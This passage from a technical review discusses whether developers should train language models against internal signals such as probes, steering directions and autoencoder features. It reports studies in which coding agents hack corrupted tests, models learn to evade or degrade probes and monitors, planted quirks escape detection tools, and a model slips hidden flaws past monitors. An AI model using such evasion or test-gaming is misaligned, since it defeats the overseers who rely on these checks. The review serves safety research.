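−log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻) + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)),

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the concept scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and λ sets the strength. At the start of training, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are zero. Without the added term, the strength of the push towards the preferred answer is proportional to σ(0), which is 0.5. If the preferred answer contains much more bold text and the added term is 2, this falls to σ(−2), about 0.12. The model therefore learns much less from a preference that bold text could explain. With a negative λ, training amplifies the concept instead.

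Steering can have the same effect. If it makes the preferred answer more probable, training on the pair changes the weights less. This applies the reasoning behind preventative steering to preferences.

#### Formatting

The team tested the methods on five formatting habits that DPO had strengthened: bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. A text search can count these, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement. To identify or steer each habit, they tried autoencoder features, differences between average activations, linear probes and probes that give tokens different weights. They also tried ReFT, which learns small edits to a model's activations.

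Token filtering and reward shaping worked best overall, usually with little loss of general ability, but results varied considerably with the tool. Most versions also reduced habits the team hadn't targeted. A linear probe for one habit often behaved like a probe for elaborate formatting in general. Autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the target habit, perhaps because several features each represented bold text in a different context.

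#### Refusals and narrower behaviours

Restoring refusals of harmful requests was harder. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased these refusals without increasing refusals of harmless requests. Filtering can remove examples that teach compliance, but reward shaping can also raise refusals above their earlier level. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

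The team first used activation steering during training to amplify refusal on the preferred answers, but adding the refusal direction to the trained model then had less effect than before. Even a direction recomputed from the trained model was somewhat weaker. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers, some of which were refusals, worked better. The steering then accounted for refusals that the data would otherwise have taught the model to avoid. Training with an added direction can therefore make that direction less effective for controlling the model, even though the loss doesn't reward a low reading.

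The methods also had limited success with behaviours tied to particular prompts, such as flattering users who asked about physics. The best intervention reduced all four of these behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented links to sensitive resources. Filtering questionable fan fiction out of the preference data didn't fully stop the model from learning to write it. Data from an earlier stage of training contained many more examples, so other preference data may have strengthened a behaviour the model had already learned.

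### Limiting a direction only at run time

A developer can also leave training unchanged and intervene while the model runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-27B, which worked as a coding agent for up to 120 turns per task. The study used tasks with corrupted tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, and the original versions of those tasks to check its coding ability.

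They found a direction for reward hacking from 24 earlier runs, by comparing sentences in which the model's reasoning moved towards cheating with sentences in which it declined to cheat. They then capped the model's activations along this direction. For a direction v of length 1 and a threshold τ, *activation capping* replaces h with

h − max(0, v·h − τ)v.

With τ = 0, an activation's value of 2 along v becomes 0, and a value of −3 stays the same. Ordinary steering would shift both by the same amount. A lower threshold changes more activations and has a stronger effect.

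The team also used gradient descent to find a direction that made sentences rejecting a hack more likely and sentences committing to one less likely. For comparison, they put rules against reward hacking in the prompt.

| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
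| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Constant shift of −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Optimised direction, cap at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Optimised direction, constant shift of 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Written rules | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Capping nearly eliminated hacking with no clear loss of coding ability. But each figure comes from only 60 runs, and the 90% interval for the original solve rate is 65% to 83%. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate loss, and the apparent rise in solve rate to 82% could be chance. Steering away from the hacking direction also pushed the model towards finishing its task, which may explain some of the increase in honest submissions.

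The written rules worked about as well as capping and were much simpler. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile, and most of the benefit disappeared when they added an instruction to ignore any rule that kept the tests from passing. But they report this result only for the written rules, so it doesn't show whether steering would have kept more of its benefit.

On questions outside coding, shifting activations along the original hacking direction lowered hacking from 42% to 28%. A new direction optimised for these questions lowered it to 6%, but raised the share of degenerate answers from 4% to 11%. Steering towards hacking along the original direction also made characters in the model's stories lie more often. Steering away from hacking made them lie less often, though this effect was smaller. Suppressing the direction could therefore change writing unrelated to cheating.

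Capping activations at run time doesn't train the model against the signal, and a developer can still record each reading before the cap changes it. But the tendency to cheat remains in the weights, so the intervention has to run whenever the developer wants its protection, and anyone who controls the model can switch it off.

### When the direction is wrong or incomplete

Ablation and steering work by changing activations along a direction, unlike a reward from a probe on a frozen copy, so they need a direction that affects the behaviour. If each unit of steering in the earlier calculation supplies γ units of sycophancy, the minimum moves to w = 1 − γm. When γ = 0, the weights learn the full unit of sycophancy however strong the steering is, even if a probe along the same direction detects sycophancy perfectly.

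The kind of causal evidence also matters. An optimised direction that activates a normally unused pathway may work well for run-time control, where only the effect counts, but removing that direction during training would do little because the model doesn't normally use it to produce the behaviour.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested how much the causal evidence contributes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on incorrect financial advice and looked for autoencoder features that changed during training. They kept features that made the original model misaligned when strengthened and made the misaligned model behave better when reversed, then chose 20 with strong effects that left the text coherent. Their method is a penalty on internal features, so it is closer to a probe in the loss than CAFT is. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is

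max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is its activity in the model being trained and z₀ is its activity in a frozen copy reading the same text. If z₀ is 0.5, a rise to 0.8 costs 0.09 and a fall to 0.3 costs nothing.

With a moderate penalty, misalignment fell from 40% to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A much stronger penalty cut it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. The same 20 features also worked when the model trained on other kinds of bad advice or on insecure code. Across six domains, an intermediate penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, raised incoherence by 2.7 points and weakened the narrow behaviour in the training data by about 4%. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison, the method had a better trade-off than preventative steering, run-time steering, inoculation prompting or a KL penalty.

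Penalising random features, or the features that changed most during training, had no effect or only a partial one, which is direct evidence that choosing features by their causal effect improved the result. That choice may also help explain why the penalty worked so much better than the probe loss in Wehner and Fritz's supervised experiment. But the probe loss conflicted directly with the training data, whereas a model in the BLOCK-EM experiment could keep giving bad financial advice and still avoid the wider misalignment.

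A causal direction from one model can fail in another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a misalignment direction from an Olmo model fine-tuned on insecure code and removed it from the same base model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. The result is a reason to repeat causal tests before reusing a direction on new data, although it doesn't test CAFT directly because the ablation came after training.

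Even a well-chosen set of features may cover only some of the ways a model can produce the behaviour. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for several passes through the data instead of one, misalignment gradually returned despite strong penalties. They had applied the penalty at layer 20, so they froze all later layers to test whether changes there were bypassing it, but misalignment still returned. It disappeared when they replaced the layer 20 activations with those of the original model at each generated token. Misalignment therefore still depended on the activations at layer 20, probably along directions their features didn't cover.

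A new search at that layer found other features that could control misalignment, and blocking these as well kept misalignment consistently lower. A developer who watched only the original 20 features could miss the new route, as in the earlier example with two routes to cheating.

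## Keeping a test that training has not touched

Ustaomeroglu and Qu learned that misalignment had returned because they kept testing the model's behaviour instead of relying on the 20 features they were penalising. Any developer who trains on an internal signal needs a measure like this, which can reveal a failure while the signal looks good. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* treats this as the real red line and credits the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo with the best statement of it. Developers may train on any proxy for good behaviour, but they must keep some measures out of training and not train on "anything remotely similar" to them.

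The second half of the condition is harder to meet, because two measures that look different can still fail together. According to the review, they may have the same blind spots, or both may get worse when training optimises one of them.

Suppose a probe catches 80 of a model's 100 lies, and a second test catches 16 of the other 20. If training on the probe removes the 80 lies it detects, the second test can still catch most of the rest. If the second test instead had the same blind spots as the probe, it would catch none of the 20, and the model would look honest on both. The second test can also decline during training. It might catch those 16 lies beforehand but perhaps only 4 afterwards, because the changes that lower the probe's score also disturb whatever the second test reads.

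A developer can look for shared blind spots before training by running the second test on lies that the probe missed. Decline appears only during training, and measuring it takes new examples labelled by other means. Refitting a probe helps with decline. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that new probes still worked after training against continuously updated ones. Refitting does not help with blind spots, because a new probe fitted to the same kind of examples will miss whatever those examples leave out.

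### How much a pass is worth

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott gives a simple argument for keeping a detector out of training. Suppose 90% of the models a developer trains are misaligned, and a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and trains another with a randomly chosen method, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%, because he assumes that a small change to the weights can make a misaligned model pass. He presents the 50% as a mathematical result and the 10% as a judgement about how training would go.

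He compares this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first one who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the question, so people look up the answer before they reach him.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects that training on a measure can also make more models aligned in the first place. Whether it is worth doing depends on two effects, which a single formula combines. If a test catches a share d of misaligned models and wrongly fails a share f of aligned ones, then for a model that passes,

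odds of misalignment = odds before the test × (1 − d)/(1 − f).

Suppose 10% of candidate models are misaligned, and a probe catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of aligned models. Of 1,000 candidates, 20 misaligned and 855 aligned models pass, so 2.3% of the models that pass are misaligned. Now suppose that training on the probe lowers the share of misaligned candidates to 4%, but the probe then catches only 10% of them and still wrongly flags 5% of aligned models. Then 36 misaligned and 912 aligned models pass, so 3.8% of the models that pass are misaligned.

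| | Misaligned before the test | Share of these caught | Misaligned among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe kept out of training | 10% | 80% | 2.3% |
| Probe used in training | 4% | 10% | 3.8% |
| Break-even point | 2.4% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Probe used in training and still accurate | 4% | 80% | 0.9% |

Training produced fewer misaligned models, but the model the developer ended up with was more likely to be misaligned. Training cut the odds of misalignment before the test by a factor of about 2.7, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 24 (misaligned to aligned). But the share of misaligned models that pass the test rose from 20% to 90%, a factor of 4.5. To keep the risk the same, training would have to cut the odds by 4.5 as well, lowering the share of misaligned models to about 2.4%. If the probe stayed as accurate as before, training would clearly be worthwhile.

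A test can also become worse than useless. If the probe flagged 2% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones, passing would raise the probability of misalignment from 4% to 4.1%. The reply gives the example of rewarding models for confessing few mistakes. A dishonest model can deny all its mistakes and so score better than a mostly aligned model that confesses some.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a frontier model. The calculation also treats misalignment as a yes-or-no property, assumes that training leaves the false-alarm rate at 5%, and counts every misaligned model equally, although the ones that pass the test may be the most dangerous.

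Suppose the developer adds a second test that also catches 80% of misaligned models with 5% false alarms, and its errors are independent of the probe's. If a model must pass both, the risk falls to 0.5% without training on the probe and 0.8% with it. Leaving the probe out of training is still better, but the gap is now small in absolute terms. If training on the probe also cuts the second test's detection rate to 10%, the risk with training is 3.6%, about seven times the risk without it. This is why the condition covers measures that resemble the one used in training.

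### Discarding and retraining

The calculation that suggests rejecting failed models puts no pressure on the test holds only if each new model is an independent draw. According to the reply to MacDermott, that is very unrealistic. Successive runs are nearly identical, and even quite different training methods come from the same community of researchers, so if one method fails for a deep reason, the others may fail for it too.

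Take the extreme case, in which either all of a developer's models are aligned or all are misaligned, with a 10% chance of the latter. If the first model passes the probe, the risk is 2.3%, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the odds of misalignment become

1/9 × 0.80/0.05 × 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.37,

a probability of 27%. The failure is strong evidence that something is wrong with the method, and the later pass does not cancel it. A developer who reported only the pass would understate the risk more than tenfold. Real attempts lie somewhere between this case and full independence, so the record of failed models has to accompany the one that passed.

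Discarding failed models is also expensive. In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so a developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does, and in the reply's scenario each run costs $10 billion. A company facing that cost will be tempted to adjust the failed model until it passes. If the test's results guide those adjustments, the test gradually becomes a training signal, with the developer instead of an algorithm choosing the changes. MacDermott concedes that developers can overfit to a held-out measure this way, though he thinks it happens far less than under direct training.

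The reply recommends running a good test on models that the developer never intends to release, to find out which training methods produce bad models, and then dropping those methods. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on the same problem, suggests another way to use a failed test ("CoT" is chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). A language model describes the misbehaviour in general terms, the developer turns the description into a principle, and training teaches that principle instead of penalising the flagged answers. The essay predicts that this would teach less concealment than a penalty, but offers no experiment. Both methods let the test influence the next model, so a developer should want another test in reserve.

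### Do held-out measures really stay independent?

The most direct evidence concerns text judges. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The researchers gave the programs from those runs to three judges that had not been used in training.

| Judge | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −34% | −50% to −19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −33% | −51% to −14% |
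| GLM 5.1 | −30% | −48% to −12% |

The held-out judges lost 70–80% as much accuracy as the judge the model was trained against, although different companies had built them. None of the judges had changed, so the loss must have come from the programs the model now wrote. The judges shared a weakness, and a developer who compared them on stored answers before training could easily have missed it. The intervals are wide, and all four judges had the same instructions, which may explain part of the shared weakness. Wong and colleagues add that the judges might have stayed accurate if they had been stronger or had better prompts. Even so, a second language model reading the same text is a poor choice for the only held-out test.

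Internal measures can also fail without any training against them. The 2026 review describes experiments from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which models learned to cheat on a coding task through reinforcement learning, with no probe involved in the reward. Probes fitted to other kinds of deception had an AUROC of about 0.99 before training and between 0.38 and 0.66 afterwards. (At 0.38, a cheating answer usually scores lower than an honest one.) Refitting these probes on the trained model didn't solve the problem, but a new probe fitted to examples of the cheating itself reached 1.00.

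The models seem to have stopped treating this kind of cheating as deceptive. The share of responses that endorsed it as acceptable rose from 10–40% before training to 45–65% after. A probe for deception can't flag conduct that the model no longer represents as deception, even if the probe was kept out of training. The drift was no larger when Taufeeque and colleagues added a probe penalty. This suggests that the penalty didn't cause all of the drift in Wong and colleagues' runs, though the review warns that penalties may do more damage on tasks where honest answers are harder to find.

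Keeping a measure out of training is therefore necessary but not enough. The developer also has to know how well the measure works on the finished model, which requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour. Cheating on a coding test is easy to label. Hidden aims are harder to label, so researchers usually train one into a model on purpose and see whether their tools can find it.

### Testing the test on planted behaviours

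Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behaviour a *model organism*. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined whether success on such models carries over to others. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They trained 61 models, using seven training methods and two small base models from the OLMo and Gemma families.

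The methods included fine-tuning on example conversations, fine-tuning on documents that described the quirk, and DPO. The most realistic method added the quirk to the data for OLMo's original preference training, while the other six trained it in afterwards. The team adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, and most were within six percentage points of the realistic version. Any large difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would then have to come from something other than the quirk's strength.

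The tools tested included activation oracles, which answered questions about activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. A language model that hadn't been told the quirk then tried to identify it from the answers. Success varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to another. The realistic version was usually among the hardest to interpret. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so luck in training doesn't explain the pattern.

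The largest drop came from *distillation*, in which one model learns from answers that another has written. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 more models this way. The distilled models showed the quirk about as often as the original models, but the oracles identified it 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in the originals. The identification rate was 5.6% for models distilled from a DPO-trained teacher. The team suggests that the usual training data are stylistically odd and leave a trace that tools can detect, whereas a distilled model learns the quirk from ordinary-looking answers.

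A developer who measured a tool on the easy models would badly overestimate it. If the test in the earlier example really caught 32% of misaligned models instead of 80% (the same proportional drop), the risk that a passing model is misaligned would be 7.4% instead of 2.3%.

The results also strengthen the case for comparison runs without a probe, because the seven methods produced models that differed greatly in readability even though none of the methods used an internal signal.

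Most of the tools did best when they could compare the model with a copy from before the quirk was planted. Developers keep earlier copies of their own models, but when a trait grows gradually through training, no earlier copy is an obvious baseline. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of the main results. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were benign, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the tools would detect deception in a frontier model. But they are a reason to distrust any detection rate that comes from a single way of planting the behaviour.

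### Which measures to keep back

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a comment in which Bronson Schoen treats the measures as a sequence from behaviour to written reasoning to activations. Activations come last in that sequence, so on this argument they should be the last thing to train on.

The 2026 review reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and favors training on probes over training on the chain of thought. Developers can hold back probes fitted to other data or other layers, and fit new ones afterwards. If training moves a computation out of the written reasoning and into the activations, no monitor that reads the reasoning will find it. People can also read chains of thought directly but need tools to interpret activations, so a probe penalty removes less of the information auditors were already using. The review acknowledges that a probe penalty also changes the text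 a model writes. It recommends more caution about using probes in training if they turn out to be more closely linked to monitors of written reasoning than past work suggests.

Both arguments depend on how independent different probes are, and the evidence is mixed. Taufeeque and colleagues' deception probes failed together, but their probe for the specific cheating worked perfectly. A set of deception probes at different layers may therefore amount to fewer independent tests than there are probes.

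The essay also considers training on many measures at once, on the theory that a model will find it easier to behave well than to satisfy them all dishonestly. It cites an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws into code. Reasoning helped the model when training used only an output monitor or only a reasoning monitor. When training used both, the model could no longer use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the reasoning monitor. This is a good argument for training on varied signals, but establishing the result required a separate measure of whether the flaws were present. A developer who had trained on every available measure wouldn't have one.

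How much training degrades a measure may also depend on what else the reward encourages. Kaufmann and colleagues, cited in the essay, sort rewards on written reasoning by whether they support, conflict with or are unrelated to the reward for the final answer. Training with conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful to a monitor, as their framework had predicted. A reward for clear reasoning might therefore be fairly safe, while a penalty for mentioning a hack that still increases the reward would not be. Nobody has tested whether the same sorting works for internal signals.

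### What developers do now

Schoen objects that companies assume a training method causes no concealment until someone proves that it does, and he expects them to treat internal signals the same way if the signals help with capabilities or deployment. His examples concern written reasoning. He says that Anthropic originally trained against its models' chains of thought. He also objects that OpenAI has its own evidence that training can teach concealment, yet continues to shape written reasoning through *deliberative alignment* without showing that this method avoids the problem.

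In deliberative alignment, a copy of the model is told to reason about a set of safety rules, and the developer fine-tunes the model on that reasoning and the resulting answers. In the original version, the judge in the later reinforcement learning stage didn't see the reasoning. So OpenAI trained on the chain of thought but didn't use it to set the reward. The essay considers the fine-tuning stage probably harmless, because the model imitates reasoning that agrees with the answer and has little room to learn hidden reasoning, though it calls these arguments vague. For an auditor, "we do not penalise the chain of thought" is a weaker assurance than "we do not train on it".

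Companies have so far used model internals mainly for purposes other than testing alignment. Nanda replied to Schoen that researchers hadn't really shown that internals are useful for anything important yet "other than misuse probes", which monitor conversations for harmful use of a model. He and his colleagues published work on production-ready probes for Google's Gemini in January 2026, and Wong and colleagues took their probe design from it. Misuse probes do not test whether the model's own aims are good, so their success is little evidence that interpretability can serve as the held-out test for alignment.

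Nanda also objects to treating interpretability as a single test that training either preserves or destroys. Non-linear probes may still work when linear ones break, and activation oracles may still work when all probes break. He thinks it would be easy to show that some training method causes concealment. Critics would also have to show either that the method fails at its purpose and only spoils the evaluation, or that the tool it spoils was worth having. This was easier to argue for the chain of thought because anyone can read it and it was already useful.

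Nanda earlier doubted that interpretability is a dependable test, and mentioning it in a system card doesn't by itself answer that doubt. For an internal measure to be a dependable test, it would need a known detection rate on problems planted in several different ways, and the developer would have to be prepared to delay or withdraw a model because of the result. Szablewski and colleagues had trouble finding harmless quirks with several of their tools, even when they had an earlier copy of the model for comparison, which independently supports Nanda's doubt.

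Schoen's worry still holds despite this objection, because it is more about habits than today's tools. Training one model on a weak probe does not stop a better test from working on a later model. But a company that has come to rely on internal signals in training will find it hard to stop once the tools are good enough for audits, and it may never have measured how much training on those signals would weaken the later test.

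## Criteria for deciding whether to train on an internal signal

A company is less likely to drift into relying on internal signals if it decides before a training run what evidence it will require. Researchers who have proposed criteria agree on more than the dispute over the "Most Forbidden Technique" suggests.

### Published criteria

The 2026 review that answered Mowshowitz's prohibition would apply the label "forbidden" only to methods that break its conditions. Its case for training on internals depends on holding out measures that don't fail when the training signal does, and on passing no gradient through the probe. It also favours tasks where honest policies are easy to find, with high KL and detector penalties. The review reports that in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, all four models stayed honest when trained with both penalties high enough, and passed as many tests as models with no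 incentive to cheat.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda worries least about uses that only influence which behaviour a model learns when the training data fit several, uses that pass no gradient through the probe, and uses unrelated to safety. He worries most about schemes that keep refitting the probe.

Wong and colleagues end with practical recommendations for reinforcement learning:

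- Choose judges for robustness and for errors that don't follow a pattern, not only for accuracy.
- Use larger judges.
- Fit probes to examples from the task itself where this is feasible.
- Set thresholds to catch more hacks, and accept more false alarms.
- With probes, drop flagged answers instead of penalising them.
- Include easier problems.

They add that none of their methods fully stopped reward hacking without affecting performance, and that monitoring doesn't replace careful design of the task.

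All three works predict that internal signals will work best when the model has an easy, acceptable alternative to the behaviour the signal detects. They disagree about how strong the penalty should be. The review recommends strong penalties, but Wong and colleagues found that a probe's scores tended to drift further as its penalty made up more of the reward. Reading the signal from a frozen copy of the model removes part of this conflict, since the copy's scores can't drift. Wong and colleagues instead probed the model being trained, because they consider that the most realistic set-up for large-scale training.

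Refitting is also disputed. The review suggests that periodic refits might help, but reports that they made little difference to honesty in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. There is no agreement on timing either. In *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, Lee would train on internals only at the very end, and complains that companies already work in the wrong order by teaching a model to be harmless before they continue with reinforcement learning for capabilities. But reward hacking arises during that reinforcement learning, so a developer who follows Lee's rule can't use a probe to prevent it at that stage.

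### Seven gates

None of these works gives an order for applying its criteria. The sequence and pass marks below are a synthesis of the evidence and arguments so far, and nobody has tested the sequence as a whole. Checks that need only stored answers and the existing model come before those that need new training, so that a weak signal can be rejected with less work.

#### 1. Are signals from outputs insufficient?

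The developer should first fix any known flaws in the task's scoring, then compare the probe with the best affordable text judge on the same labelled answers. The probe passes if it catches many cases the judge misses, or if it does about as well at much lower cost. Otherwise, the developer should train on the text signal and keep the probe for auditing.

In some experiments internal probes work better than grading the model's outputs, and in others they work worse. Goodfire's probes were better than Gemma's written grades for selecting interventions, but Wong and colleagues' judge did far better than their probe on biographies. The advice not to train on internal signals when outputs are good enough is based on the argument, rather than on experiments, that such training would put an audit tool at risk for little gain.

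#### 2. Does the probe hold up on new data?

The developer needs to know a probe's recall and false-positive rate at the threshold the run will use, measured on new topics, on other forms of the behaviour and on answers from a partly trained model. A high AUROC on data like the fitting set isn't enough. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate these rates precisely. If the probe catches 80 of 100 labelled hacks, its true recall could plausibly be between 72% and 88%. If it catches 320 of 400, the range narrows to 76–84%.

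Experiments provide good support for requiring a probe to generalize before training a model on its signal. Wong and colleagues' biography probe missed most of the hacks that emerged in training, and Szablewski and colleagues' tools did much worse on distilled models. A probe that doesn't generalize may still be useful on the narrow kind of text where it works.

#### 3. Does changing the signal change the behaviour?

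The developer removes the information the probe reads, including any copies that a newly fitted probe can find. This should reduce the behaviour much more than removing the same number of random directions does. Adding the probe's direction should produce the behaviour, and refusals, general ability and other control behaviours should barely change.

*Probing is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that studies of probes almost always report how well the probes separate examples but mostly omit these causal tests. It cites an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which a probe detected a model's recognition that it was being evaluated with an AUROC of about 0.83, but steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the behaviour. That probe might be good enough for monitoring, but it would fail the causal test for use in training.

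After a failure, the developer should avoid any use in which the model can lower its score by changing its activations. The direct experimental support for the requirement comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu, whose penalties worked much better on features chosen for their causal effect than on random ones. For reward penalties on a live model, the requirement is supported by argument rather than direct experiments.

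#### 4. Are the probe's errors free of patterns that training could exploit?

No real monitor has purely random errors, so the developer has to look for groups of hacks that the probe tends to miss. Wong and colleagues automated this search. A language model reads many answers and lists attributes that distinguish some of them, and the researchers then check which attributes correlate with the monitor's mistakes.

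Even a weak correlation between an attribute and the judge's accuracy on hacks can matter. One attribute had a correlation of only −0.03, but it appeared in 29% of the hacks from runs with the judge, compared with 5% of those from unmonitored runs.

The probe must have adequate recall in every known group, not only on average. If recall is too low in one group, the developer can refit the probe with examples from that group or add a monitor that covers it, then test again on fresh data. Experiments by Wong and colleagues and by Egashira and colleagues make this one of the best-supported criteria, but a developer can check only the groups someone has thought of.

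#### 5. Is an acceptable policy easy to learn and well rewarded?

What counts as adequate recall depends on the rewards. Suppose a hack earns H if the probe misses it, an honest attempt earns a on average before any penalty, and a flagged answer loses P. If the probe has recall t and false-positive rate f, honest work earns more when

a − fP > H − tP, or equivalently t − f > (H − a)/P.

In Wong and colleagues' coding task, t − f had to exceed 0.65 when the model could solve 35% of the problems. On stored answers, the judge scored 0.635 and the probe scored 0.41, both below the threshold.

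A larger penalty lowers the required value of t − f but makes the reward depend more on the monitor. Using easier problems also lowers it, without increasing that dependence. At a success rate of 49%, t − f need only exceed 0.51.

The inequality should hold by a clear margin in the weakest group from the previous gate. The starting model should also produce acceptable answers fairly often, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model tries. If either condition fails, the task should change, for example by using easier problems or giving the model some reward for admitting that it can't solve one.

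Experiments support this criterion, though the formula simplifies them by comparing only average rewards. The review contrasts *The Obfuscation Atlas* with work by Gupta and Jenner, who rewarded models for producing the outputs the probe detected, so no honest policy could earn a high reward. About 30% of the resulting probe evasion remained when the original and trained models read identical text, so the activations themselves had changed.

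#### 6. Has the developer reserved independent measures?

A measure can lose its value even if it looks different from the training signal. In *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against*, a team at Aether Research trained Qwen3-8B on a coding task that rewarded cheating. They penalised the model using either a text judge or a probe on a frozen copy of it, then examined the monitors they had left out of training.

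The team separates two kinds of failure. In *evasion*, the model's hacks receive lower scores than before. In *degradation*, the monitor becomes worse at telling hacks from honest answers. They measure degradation with d′, the gap between the average scores of hacks and honest answers in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with equal spread,

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

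where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In one run against a weak judge, the d′ of a much stronger judge not used in training fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.81. The probes fell to chance because they still gave hacks high scores but had started to score honest answers highly too.

In the study, training against a probe degraded the text judges, perhaps more than it degraded another probe. Training against a strong judge seemed to improve most other monitors. The team couldn't have predicted the direction of these effects. The error bars are wide, and the study used one model and one task, so the pattern may not carry over. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a text judge will remain a sound test after training against a probe.

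A reserve check passes if it catches a known share of the cases the probe misses and still separates labelled examples in the trial described next. At least one reserve should test the behaviour as directly as possible, for example with hidden tests that training never uses. Without a reserve like this, the developer shouldn't train on the signal, because a failure could go unnoticed. Experiments have found that reserves can fail together, but the need for a reserve is supported by argument rather than experiment.

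#### 7. Did a trial succeed on a small model whose true behaviour is known?

Testing a signal on stored answers can't replace a trial training run. In a Stanford student project, *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. After 100 steps, a linear probe identified correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's performance collapsed when they added that probe to the reward.

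One successful trial is weak evidence. In an earlier experiment on LeetCode problems, cited in the 2026 review, a penalty from a probe with about 80% accuracy eliminated hacking in every run and outperformed a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. In Wong and colleagues' later LeetCode experiments, however, simulated monitors outperformed the real probe. The developer therefore needs several seeds and comparison runs without the probe. Even if none of ten runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

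The trial also has to last long enough for lies the probe misses to appear. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* argues that reinforcement learning will eventually find whatever a probe misses, and that the encouraging results in *The Obfuscation Atlas* come from very short training. Its author imagines a probe that leaves one undetected lie in every 10,000 answers. With 256 answers a step, a trial of 50 steps would contain 1.3 such lies on average, and 28% of trials would contain none. A run of 400 steps would contain about ten.

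Commenters replied that a reward penalty puts only indirect pressure on the activations. One pointed out that a developer could rotate every direction in the residual stream, and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, without changing the model's output. But indirect pressure also selects for undetected lies, so the objection about length still applies.

The signal passes if true behaviour improves in nearly every seed, task performance holds up, and both the probe and the reserves still work on fresh answers. The trial should produce at least as many answers as the planned run. If the signal fails, the developer should use it more gently or only for monitoring. Experiments show that trials catch problems that static tests miss. There is much less evidence that success on a small model predicts success on a large one. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend even between 1 and 8 billion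 parameters.

### How much evidence each use needs

Monitoring an internal signal does not change the model, so a developer can start with modest evidence and correct mistakes later. The requirements for training on the signal are stricter the more ways training gives the model to lower the score on that signal without improving its behaviour.

| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Known recall and false-positive rate on new data |
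| Screening | The above, plus a reason to prefer the probe to outputs, adequate recall in the weakest group and a reserved measure |
| Reward from a frozen copy | The above, plus higher reward for honest work and a successful trial |
| Penalty on the live model | The above, plus causal evidence and little drift in the trial |
| Probe in the loss | The above, plus causal evidence that covers nearly all of the behaviour and a trial in which newly fitted probes still work |

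The order ranks each method by how much can go wrong, not by its best results. Screening is a mild intervention, but it failed to prevent hacking in some of Wong and colleagues' runs. In the study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, by contrast, adding continuously updated probes to the loss made models much less harmful.

Methods that remove or add a direction during training don't fit neatly into the table. They need the same causal evidence as a live penalty, but the reward calculation doesn't apply to them.

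How much evidence a developer needs also depends on the purpose of the training. Nanda gives the example of discouraging code cluttered with needless error handling, which people can easily check by reading the code. A developer could accept weaker evidence for such a probe, provided that the detectors for lying and reward hacking still work after the trial.

### When to stop a run

The developer should write down the stopping rules before training begins, when there is no expensive, half-finished model to defend. The figures here are suggestions, and no experiment has established them. A run should stop if:

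- The probe's reading falls but the independently measured behaviour doesn't. This is the clearest sign that training is changing the signal instead of the conduct.
- A probe on the live model scores a fixed set of stored texts more than 0.1 below its original scores on average. In the Wong run with no hacking, the probe lost nearly half its recall at an average drift of −0.2.
- A reserved measure becomes clearly worse at separating labelled hacks from honest answers, whether because hacks score lower or because honest answers score higher.
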